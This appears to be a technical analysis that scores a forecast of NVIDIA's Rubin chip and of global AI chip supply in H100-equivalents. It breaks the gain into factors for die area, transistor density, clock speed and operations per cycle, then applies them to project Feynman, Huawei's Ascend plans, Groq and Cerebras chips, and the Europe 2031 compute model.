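| B200 to Rubin | 16-bit | Share of gain | 8-bit | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-die area | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Transistor density | 1.62 | 83% | 1.62 | 35% |
| Clock frequency | 1.17 | 28% | 1.28 | 18% |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | 0.94 | −11% | 1.87 | 46% |
| Total | 1.78 | 100% | 3.89 | 100% |

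Each transistor in Rubin does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per cycle than one in the B200. A Rubin SM has about 1.50 billion transistors and a B200 SM about 1.41 billion, and the extra transistors do not raise 16-bit peak throughput. The same change to the SM is the largest source of the gain in 8-bit arithmetic.

Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 module's faster version of the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. This version of the B200 is the better baseline for scoring the forecast because Dean started from its 2,500 TFLOP/s and NVIDIA sells both it and Rubin in racks of 72.

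### Scoring the factors

| Factor | Forecast | Actual, 16-bit | Actual, 8-bit and 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New process | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everything else | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Total as stated | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Total per unit of area | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The area factor was wrong, at least for the compute dies. NVIDIA kept using two, and the reticle limit prevented it from making them a fifth larger. The company had planned a four-die package, but HWCooling mentions reports that it cancelled that version because of technical problems.

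Dean's forecast for the process factor, the number he explained least, was close whether or not the factor includes the faster clock. In the table, the process factor is the 1.6-fold gain in transistor density. Including the faster clock raises it to about 1.7 (assuming the faster B200 has the same number of SMs as the ordinary one) and lowers the factor for everything else to 0.94.

The forecast held up better than TSMC's published figures would suggest. Those figures implied a density gain of about 1.3 for an illustrative die and 1.57 for a die with only logic, both below Rubin's 1.6. One likely reason is that NVIDIA moved some communication circuits, which have few transistors for their size, off the main dies. More on-chip memory would also raise the transistor count, since a memory cell fits six transistors into 0.021 square micrometres, or about 286 million per square millimetre before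 wiring and control circuits. Rubin's count of 336 billion may also include transistors outside the two main dies. The die areas are uncertain too. With the B200 at 1,600 mm² and Rubin at the reticle limit, the density gain would be 1.5.

The factor for miscellaneous improvements depends on the number format. These improvements added nothing in 16-bit arithmetic but more than doubled throughput in the shorter formats.

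On a logarithmic scale, the chip's smaller-than-expected area accounts for 45% of the 16-bit shortfall between 6,000 and 4,000 TFLOP/s. Missing miscellaneous improvements account for another 26%. The forecast's arithmetic accounts for 17%, because its three factors multiply to 2.24, not 2.4, and the process accounts for 13%. The area share matters because the supply model excludes area from the efficiency estimate, and a Rubin chip that uses less silicon than expected leaves more for other chips.

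Vladimir, the forum user who had predicted a twofold gain, came closer for 16-bit arithmetic, with a forecast of about 5,000 TFLOP/s. Vladimir correctly assumed no growth in area and noted that the gain in FP8 would be larger. The predicted 1.4-fold increase in density was too low and that in clock speed, also 1.4-fold, was much too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

### The verdict reverses with the number format

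Dean stated the prediction in 16-bit operations but defined an H100-equivalent by TPP, which uses whichever number format gives the highest value. This mismatch seemed harmless in 2025 because 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic give the same TPP on both the H100 and the B200.

Rubin's TPP depends on the number format used to calculate it. Its 16-bit speed gives 4,000 × 16 = 64,000, while its 8-bit speed gives 17,500 × 8 = 140,000. The 4-bit speed also gives 140,000, so the higher figure doesn't depend on whether developers can train in 4 bits. Dean's 6,000 TFLOP/s would have meant a TPP of 96,000 under the old pattern, almost midway between the two.

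| Measure | H100 | Rubin | Rubin in H100s | Per unit of area (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | | | 6 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit integer | 1,979 | 250 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 130 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit floating point | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| TPP | about 15,830 | 140,000 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Shortest floating-point format on each chip | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

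Rubin's performance per unit of silicon, which the forecast called efficiency, was 19% below the prediction in 16-bit arithmetic and 77% above it when measured by TPP. In 8-bit integer arithmetic, a Rubin chip has about an eighth of the performance of an H100. Nobody would buy a Rubin for 8-bit integer work, but the gap shows why H100-equivalent figures should specify the number format.

Which figure is right for a given developer depends on how much of the work stays in 16 bits. If x is the share of arithmetic in 16 bits and the rest is in 8-bit floating point, then at peak speed

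Rubin's speed in H100s = 8.84 × (1 + x) / (1 + 3.375x)

The 1 + x appears because 16-bit work takes twice as long as 8-bit work on the H100. On Rubin it takes 4.375 times as long. If 15% of the arithmetic is in 16 bits, that portion takes up 44% of Rubin's time, and Rubin is 6.8 times as fast as an H100. The forecast of 6 matches Rubin's speedup for a developer who does a quarter of the arithmetic in 16 bits.

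Memory speed, which often limits how quickly a chip generates text, also rose about sixfold. The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, and Rubin's memory is 5.7 to 6.6 times as fast. NVIDIA projects a larger gain in training, though this is not a measured result. It expects a Rubin rack to train a model with 10 trillion weights using a quarter as many GPUs as a GB200 rack would need. On the GB200's peak figures, that would make each Rubin worth about ten H100s. The fourfold reduction exceeds Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over the GB200 in peak 8-bit throughput, so it must rely partly on faster memory, faster links or a shorter number format.

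The forecast overestimated 16-bit throughput, the quantity it was meant to predict, by 50%. When used in a model of total computing power, it was too low for developers who train mostly in 8 bits, as most large developers now do. Dean didn't foresee that NVIDIA would improve the formats so unequally, so the forecast deserves little credit for the TPP result.

### Does the uncertain die area matter?

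Everything per unit of area above assumes that Rubin's compute dies total 1,628 mm², twice the H100's area. The table also tries dies at the reticle limit, and counts the two separate input/output dies at an illustrative 200 mm² together. (HWCooling thinks that these are probably on an older process.)

| Silicon counted | Area (mm²) | 16-bit, per unit of area | TPP, per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
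| Two H100-sized compute dies | 1,628 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Two dies at the reticle limit | 1,716 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| H100-sized dies plus input/output | 1,828 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Reticle-limit dies plus input/output | 1,916 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

None of these alters either conclusion. Rubin would need a total silicon area of only about 1,320 mm² to match the predicted 2.5 in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 2,880 mm² to fall to 2.5 when measured by TPP.

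The input/output dies affect the score for the area factor. If they measured about 326 mm² together, Rubin's total area would match the 1.2-fold increase that Dean expected, though the extra silicon would do no arithmetic.

Rubin also may not be the right chip to compare with the forecast, which was about the flagship in wide use in 2027. At the end of 2026, it is still uncertain which chip that will be. Kerravala reports that NVIDIA plans to release a successor, Rubin Ultra, in 2027, and mid-generation chips can take over quickly. According to Epoch AI, the B200 first shipped in late 2024, and about a year later the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell sales. If Rubin Ultra took over as quickly, Rubin would be the most common new chip for only part of 2027.

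### Did the world make as much computing power as predicted?

Dean predicted production of 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 25 million in 2026. The best check is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates sales from company revenue, prices and disclosures. It converts chips to H100s by their speed in dense 8-bit operations instead of TPP, because developers now widely use 8-bit formats. Epoch AI says the choice usually makes little difference, since speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. The H100 and B200 fit this pattern, but the B300 does not. Its TPP is 3.8 times that of the H100, while the database counts it as only 2.5 H100s.

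Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts NVIDIA's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents by the same 8-bit definition, or 65.5% of the total. The total was therefore about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales grew steadily at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year, they would total about 13 million in 2025 and about 33 million in 2026.

The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, but shipments of Google's chips are consistent with it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 22% of the extrapolated total for the quarter, the same share that Google had at the end of 2025.

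Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that is 65.5% of the total, the world's stock was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure of more than 15 million in January 2026, but its NVIDIA revenue data ended in October.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast (TPP) | Estimate from sales (8-bit) |
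|---|---|---|
| Produced in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Produced in 2026 | 25 | about 33 |
| In existence, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| In existence, end of 2026 | 40 | about 53 |

The forecast was somewhat too low for 2025 and probably further below the actual figure for 2026. The difference for 2025 is well within the error of the data, because most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in each direction. Epoch AI's model counts 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, while NVIDIA disclosed 3 million. Correcting for this, and for a small overcount of the previous generation, would add almost a million H100-equivalents.

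Converting the sales to Dean's own unit widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 940,000 B300s through October 2025, and counting them by TPP adds 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With the rest of the year's B300s, production in 2025 would be about 15 million. (The two counts also differ in coverage: Epoch AI includes the H20, which is too slow for Dean's definition, and leaves out some smaller chipmakers.)

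The forecast seems to have been too low because it underestimated the supply of silicon. For 2025, Dean assumed that the average chip had 1.22 times the H100's performance per unit of area. NVIDIA's actual mix early that year averaged 1.20, and an all-Blackwell mix would average 1.26, so the efficiency estimate was nearly exact. Dividing 13 million by 1.22 gives about 11 million H100-sized units of silicon, compared with the 9 million in the forecast.

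The gap is wider for 2026. Dean assumed an average of 1.64, but NVIDIA sold mostly Blackwells until the autumn. If Rubins made up 4% of the year's silicon and everything else matched the faster B200, the average by 8-bit operations would be about 1.4, and 33 million H100-equivalents would need 24 million units of silicon instead of the predicted 16 million. This assumes that chips from Google and other companies perform as well per unit of area as NVIDIA's. That may be wrong, but they would have to perform far better to close the gap.

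Rubin has barely affected these totals so far. NVIDIA had recognised no revenue from it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. The illustrative figure of 240,000 Rubins for the following quarter would equal about 2.1 million H100-equivalents measured by 8-bit operations, or 1.0 million by 16-bit operations.

The same choice of measure could decide whether the forecast of 60 million H100-equivalents for 2027 looks high or low. If the 25 million units of silicon that Dean predicted for that year all went into Rubins, they would supply 110 million H100-equivalents measured by TPP or 8-bit operations, but 50 million measured by 16-bit operations.

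## How can the method be applied to chips not yet built?

The four-factor identity also works for a future chip, with ranges in place of known values:

1. Choose a number format, dense or sparse, and decide which silicon to count.
2. Take an existing chip as the baseline.
3. Set a best guess and a range for transistor density, clock frequency, operations per transistor per cycle, and die area.
4. Multiply the first three to get the gain per square millimetre. Multiply by the area ratio as well to get the gain per package.
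5. Apply the gain per square millimetre to a supply forecast in silicon area, or the gain per package to a forecast in packages.

We can apply the method to Feynman, the chip NVIDIA plans for 2028. We measure performance in dense 8-bit floating point, which most large developers now use for training. We count the area of every die that does arithmetic, including each layer of a stack, but exclude memory and separate communication dies. The baseline is Rubin, which has 17,500 TFLOP/s on about 1,628 mm², or 10.7 TFLOP/s per mm².

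### TSMC's next processes

Tom's Hardware reported that N2, the successor to N3, entered volume production at the end of 2025. After N2, TSMC names its processes in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 stands for 1.6 nanometres. A16 supplies power through the back of the die, which frees space for signal wires on the front.

The figures below come from TSMC's pages and from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The density column is for a chip that combines logic, memory and analog circuits.

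| Change of process | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Volume production of the newer process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | +10% to 15% | −25% to 30% | 1.15x | late 2025 |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.15x | |
| N2P to A16 | +8% to 10% | −15% to 20% | 1.07x to 1.10x | 2027 |
| N2 to A14 | +10% to 15% | −25% to 30% | 1.20x | 2028 |

TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and every two years for AI chips. On that schedule, A16 is the natural choice for an AI chip in 2028, since its successor, A12, arrives only in 2029. *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a supply-chain report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also forecasts that Nvidia's Feynman will use A16 and appear in the second half of 2028.

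If Rubin uses N3P, these figures have to be combined by way of N3E. Density then rises from N3P to A16 by a factor of between 1.18 (1.15 × 1.07 / 1.04) and 1.22 (1.15 × 1.10 / 1.04). Speed at equal power rises by 21% to 24%, or power at equal speed falls by 40% to 46%. The density gain would be 1.11 for N2P and 1.33 for A14.

### Larger packages and stacked dies

TSMC gives package sizes in multiples of the reticle limit, measuring the base that carries both the compute dies and the memory. It was producing 5.5-reticle packages in April 2026 and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks (TSMC, 2026). Ten compute dies would be five times as many as Rubin has.

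These plans can slip. In 2025 TSMC intended to have a 9.5-reticle package in volume production in 2027, according to Converge Digest. In October 2026 the company said that its 9- and 14-reticle versions were still in development (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). The current size is at least manufacturable, with a yield of over 98% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). For packages above 9.5 reticles, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects a cheaper method called CoPoS in the second half of 2028 (TechNews, *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香*, 2026).

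NVIDIA's plans have already run into this limit. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) describes the company's March 2026 roadmap, which included a Rubin Ultra in 2027 with four compute dies and 100,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, twice Rubin's sparse figure. Two weeks later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a newspaper report that the chip would keep two dies because four would need a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) repeated the report but warned that it was unofficial.

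A forecast of Rubin Ultra's performance per package taken from the roadmap would now be too high by a factor of about two. A forecast of performance per square millimetre would hardly have changed, because the four-die chip offered twice the performance on twice the silicon.

The rack for Rubin Ultra may also be late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), SemiAnalysis expects a delay of more than a year because of trouble with a large circuit board that connects the GPUs. NVIDIA answered that its roadmap was "intact" but didn't say whether the dates had changed.

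NVIDIA plans to stack GPU dies in Feynman. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) points out that nobody has yet worked out how to cool the lower dies in mass production. So far, chipmakers have mostly stacked cache memory, which gives off little heat. NVIDIA could do the same with Feynman, and moving cache to another layer would leave more room for arithmetic on the main dies.

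Stacking dies doesn't save any wafers. Two 800 mm² dies in a stack use 1,600 mm² of silicon but take up only 800 mm² of the package. Dividing performance by the footprint would therefore make the chip look twice as efficient per unit of silicon as it is.

The Next Platform guessed that Feynman would have at least eight GPU dies, because it assumed that High-NA EUV, a new type of printing machine, would halve the maximum die size. That assumption seems wrong for TSMC, which plans no process using these machines before 2030.

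### A forecast for Feynman

The ranges in the next table are judgments, and each should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

| Factor, Rubin to Feynman | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.25 | 1.04 to 1.50 |
| Clock frequency | 1.10 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| Operations per transistor per cycle, 8-bit | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.62 |
| **Gain per mm²** | 1.65 | 1.13 to 2.41 |
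| Compute-die area | 1.40 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| **Gain per package** | 2.31 | 1.4 to 3.8 |

The best guess for density is slightly above TSMC's figures, because Rubin's density rose by more than those figures implied. A16 would allow a clock speed about 15% higher at the same power per square millimetre, but a stacked chip may have to run slower.

The number of operations per transistor per cycle is the hardest factor to predict. Wider tensor cores raised it 1.87-fold in Rubin. NVIDIA could make a similar change again, or use the new transistors for cache and communication, which would lower the factor.

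The best guess for area, 2.8 dies, is a compromise between two dies and four, since NVIDIA can't sell a package with a fraction of a die. With the other factors at their best guesses, a two-die Feynman would reach about 29,000 TFLOP/s and a four-die one about 58,000. The full range is 24,000 to 67,000 TFLOP/s.

Per unit of silicon, Feynman would be equivalent to 7.3 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic (range 5.0 to 10.6). A gain of 1.65x over two years is 1.28x a year, or 1.18x a year if the chip came a year late.

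Calculating power helps check whether the best guesses are consistent. The transistors would use about 43% less power at the same speed, but each square millimetre would hold 1.25 times as many, running 10% faster and doing 1.2 times as much arithmetic. If power rises with clock speed to the exponent 2.5, and energy rises in proportion to the arithmetic, power per square millimetre would be about 1.08 times Rubin's. That is feasible for dies lying side by side. Two stacked dies would give off 2.2 times as much heat as Rubin per square millimetre of footprint, so the materials between die and coolant would need less than half the thermal resistance that Rubin's design allows. A chip with two full layers of arithmetic would therefore probably need a slower clock than the table assumes.

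### How the errors combine

Multiplying the low ends in the table gives 0.9, and multiplying the high ends gives 6.0. If the four factors are independent, that range is much too wide for a 90% range, because all four are unlikely to turn out low, or all four high, at once.

On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent factors add up. Let s be the logarithm of the number by which the best guess is multiplied or divided to reach the ends of its range. For density that number is 1.2, so s is 0.18. Then, if the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale,

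s²(total) = s²(density) + s²(clock) + s²(operations) + s²(area)

= 0.033 + 0.020 + 0.090 + 0.113 = 0.256

The square root is 0.506, and e^0.506 is 1.66. Dividing and multiplying 2.31 by 1.66 gives the range of 1.4 to 3.8.

Area contributes 44% of the variance, operations per transistor per cycle contribute 35%, and density and clock together contribute the remaining 21%. Knowing the exact density of Feynman's TSMC process would reduce the 1.66 only to 1.60, whereas knowing the number of dies would reduce it to 1.46.

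Correlated factors add another term for each pair:

2 × correlation × s(first factor) × s(second factor)

| Assumption | 90% range for the gain per package |
|---|---|
| All factors independent | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| Density and clock correlated at 0.7 | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | 1.1 to 5.0 |
| All factors perfectly correlated | 0.9 to 6.0 |
| Area and clock correlated at −0.7 | 1.5 to 3.6 |

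Density and clock are probably correlated because both depend on the process. The correlation widens the overall range only a little, since neither factor contributes much to it, but it makes some bad outcomes far more likely. Suppose A16 is late and NVIDIA has to build its 2028 chip on N3P, with no gain in density or clock. The gain per square millimetre would then be 1.2 instead of 1.65, all of it from design. If density and clock were independent, the chance of both factors being 1.0 or lower would be about 1 in 350. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious delay should put that chance at about 1 in 10.

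The last row shows the opposite effect. A chip with more silicon is harder to cool and may have to run slower, so the two errors partly cancel and the range narrows.

### Epoch AI's 2022 model

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, used fewer factors and a physical limit. It started with 21 candidate features of GPUs and kept two, the number of cores and the process size. On 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, these explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of throughput. The measure was 32-bit throughput of the ordinary cores, without tensor cores. The fitted equations were

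log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

log₁₀(cores) = −221.65 + 0.1113 × year

log₁₀(process size) = 128.88 − 0.0633 × year

Doubling the cores therefore raises throughput 1.89-fold, and halving the process size raises it another 1.32-fold. The second and third equations describe the typical GPU. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the fastest GPUs in the data, with throughput doubling every 2.69 years, or growing 1.29x a year.

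The model then stops each trend at a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size that Epoch AI drew at random from a distribution mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, down to a minimum of very roughly a million. In a thousand simulated futures, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Throughput ended up between 100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s.

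Rubin's 130 TFLOP/s is already inside that final range, though near the bottom. It is also 38% higher than the 94 TFLOP/s that the first equation gives for a 3-nanometre chip with Rubin's 28,672 ordinary cores. The difference comes from clock speed, which Epoch AI left out because it had changed little for years. The equation in effect assumes 1.64 GHz for such a chip, while Rubin's figures imply 2.27 GHz.

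NVIDIA's flagships have improved more slowly than forecast. Starting from the H100's 67 TFLOP/s, doubling every 2.69 years would have taken them to about 188 TFLOP/s in 2026. But AMD's MI300X reached 163 TFLOP/s in 2023, so the shortfall partly reflects what NVIDIA chose to build. Deutscher (2026), in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*, reports that NVIDIA plans a chip for scientific simulation in 2028 with more than 50,000 ordinary cores. At Rubin's clock speed, it would reach about 227 TFLOP/s.

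In the model, designers use fewer transistors per core over time, but NVIDIA has done the reverse. The number of transistors per ordinary core rose from 4.7 million in the H100 to 11.7 million in Rubin, because so many of them are now in tensor cores and cache. Rubin does 31 times as much arithmetic in its 16-bit tensor cores as in its ordinary 32-bit cores. The forecast may be right about the ceiling but miss nearly all the growth that matters for AI.

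Process size has also become a worse input. The nominal size falls from 2 nanometres for N2 to 1.4 for A14, which would double the density if it were a real length. But TSMC promises only 1.23 times the density for logic and 1.2 times for a mixed chip.

Epoch AI considered die size, but argued that the growing number of cores already accounted for it. It also argued that even a tenfold increase in die size would raise performance only about threefold, based on Pollack's rule that performance grows with the square root of a processor's complexity. That rule applies to making a single core more complex. It doesn't fit a GPU, where a second die adds a second set of cores, and the B200's two dies roughly doubled its peak throughput. Epoch AI also said that its model ignored three-dimensional chips, which NVIDIA plans for 2028.

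### When the process hardly improves: Huawei's Ascend chips

For the Chinese company Huawei, the density factor in the identity can barely grow. US export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and its main manufacturer is now SMIC, a Chinese company that can't buy the EUV machines TSMC uses to print its newest chips.

Huawei first raised performance by using more silicon. The Ascend 910C of 2025 joins two dies of the earlier 910B and reaches 800 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Each die is about 665 mm² by outside estimates, so the chip delivers 0.60 TFLOP/s per mm². That is half the H100's figure but 1.6 times that of the A100, which TSMC made on a process of the same class. Design and clock speed can therefore still raise performance per mm² a good deal on an old process.

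In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap with throughput figures but no die areas. The table treats them as dense.

| Ascend chip | Planned date | Throughput (TFLOP/s) | TPP | TPP in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | early 2025 | 800 in 16-bit | 12,800 | 0.8 |
| 950 | 2026 | 1,000 in 8-bit | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| 960 | late 2027 | 2,000 in 8-bit | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| 970 | late 2028 | 4,000 in 8-bit | 32,000 | 2.0 |

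The growth rate depends heavily on the starting chip. The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, perhaps because Huawei went back to using less silicon per package. TPP grows 1.66x a year from the first 950, in early 2026, to the 970, but only 1.28x a year from the 910C to the 970. Even if Huawei keeps to the plan, the 970 will come out two years after Rubin with less than a quarter of Rubin's TPP.

The identity gives a rough estimate of how much silicon Huawei's plan would take. From the H100 to the B200, on nearly the same process, NVIDIA increased performance per square millimetre by a factor of at most about 1.26. If Huawei achieves a factor of 1.25 in each of the two steps from the 950 to the 970, the combined gain is 1.56. The remaining factor of 2.56 needed for the planned fourfold increase has to come from more silicon or a better process at SMIC. If a better process contributed a factor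 of 1.3, each 970 would still need about twice as much silicon as a 950.

Huawei can also connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and reaches 307,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.7 times as much as a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. Based on the estimated die sizes, it uses 4.4 times as much compute silicon. This works for a customer who needs one large system, but the number of good dies SMIC can make still limits China's total computing power.

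More silicon also uses more electricity. Europe 2031's compute forecast puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which implies that the average Chinese installation supplies about 40% as much computing power per watt as installations elsewhere.

### Do chips still follow one trend?

The analysis so far treats AI chips as variations on one design, with large matrix multipliers on the die and separate stacks of memory beside it, but some newer chips are built differently. Groq's chips keep all their memory on the processor die, and Cerebras builds a processor from almost a whole wafer. If chips now differ this much, a trend in peak throughput may be a poor guide to what they can do.

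The objection is right about peak throughput, as one of NVIDIA's product plans shows. The Next Platform describes a rack of 256 Groq LP30 chips that NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin. The second column here shows the rack's figures divided by 256.

| | Rubin | Groq LP30 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | 17,500 | 1,230 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 22 | 156 |
| Memory size (GB) | 288 | 0.5 |
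| Speed at 2 operations per byte (TFLOP/s) | 44 | 312 |
| Speed at 1,000 operations per byte (TFLOP/s) | 17,500 | 1,230 |

The last two rows follow from a simple rule:

speed = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory speed × operations per byte read)

When a chip generates text for one user, it reads each 8-bit weight once and uses it for one multiply-add, which is 2 operations per byte. The Groq chip is then 7 times as fast as Rubin. When a chip processes a long prompt, it uses each weight thousands of times, and Rubin is 14 times as fast as the Groq chip. The two chips are equally fast at about 56 operations per byte, which means generating text for 28 users at once, ignoring the memory that each user's conversation takes up.

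Area accounting can deal with this, provided that the forecaster names the workload. The calculation becomes a sum over designs:

total computing power for a workload = sum of (silicon area of each design × its speed per mm² on that workload)

If an LP30 die measured 700 mm², an illustrative figure, then per square millimetre it would be 16 times as fast as Rubin for the single user, and Rubin would be 6 times as fast as the LP30 for the long prompt.

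The Groq LP30's memory is part of its die area, while Rubin's is in separate stacks that the usual count leaves out, so the LP30 looks worse per square millimetre than it would if all silicon were counted. A forecast of speed per square millimetre also leaves out memory capacity. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights fits in four Rubins, but a buyer would need 2,000 LP30s to run it at all.

The method is easier to apply to wafer-scale chips. Cerebras's WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², 57 times the area of the H100's die, and the company advertises 125,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Its performance per package is far above any trend. Its throughput per square millimetre is 2.2 times the H100's and slightly higher than Rubin's, but it would be lower if the advertised figure assumes sparsity.

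Chips within one generation can differ, especially in memory speed. SemiAnalysis lists the Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA meant for processing prompts, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic with a memory speed of 2 terabytes per second. Each of Rubin's two dies has 17,500 TFLOP/s and up to 11 terabytes per second. The CPX was missing from the March 2026 roadmap, so a forecaster who had reserved silicon for it would have had to reassign that silicon to another chip.

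Summing over chip designs requires knowing each design's share of the silicon, which depends on what NVIDIA's customers want in 2028. While GPUs and Google's similar TPUs take up most of the silicon, a single trend for all designs is a reasonable shortcut, but it gets less reliable the further ahead the forecast goes.

### What Europe 2031 changed in the AI 2027 forecast

Europe 2031 applied Dean's supply model to a longer period. It also projected supply from past growth and production bottlenecks, but expected growth to slow more sharply. By its account, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast had AI computing reaching 435 gigawatts by 2030, whereas Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts in 2031. In its forecast, annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to around 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031.

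The main bottleneck also changed from packaging and memory to EUV machines, and Europe 2031 checks its total against their capacity. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, which could print enough chips from 2026 onward to use 780 to 870 gigawatts. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts of chips, slightly more than the forecast needs. The margin would be smaller if many chips made in 2026 and 2027 were retired before 2031, though about 30 gigawatts of the total already existed at the start of 2026 and doesn't require new chips.

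Europe 2031 counts in gigawatts because its readers plan power grids and because Europe and the United States use the same chips. Comparing the two regions therefore doesn't require a breakdown of chip performance. The EUV check still depends on one of the factors, watts per square millimetre, because a machine prints a certain area of silicon. If chips drew 20% more power per square millimetre, the same machines would support 20% more gigawatts from the same area of silicon.

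The amount of computing that a given number of gigawatts can run also depends on chip efficiency. At Dean's 2027 figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent, 370 gigawatts would run about 670 million of them. If efficiency per watt improved by 1.2x a year for four more years, the same power would run 1.4 billion.
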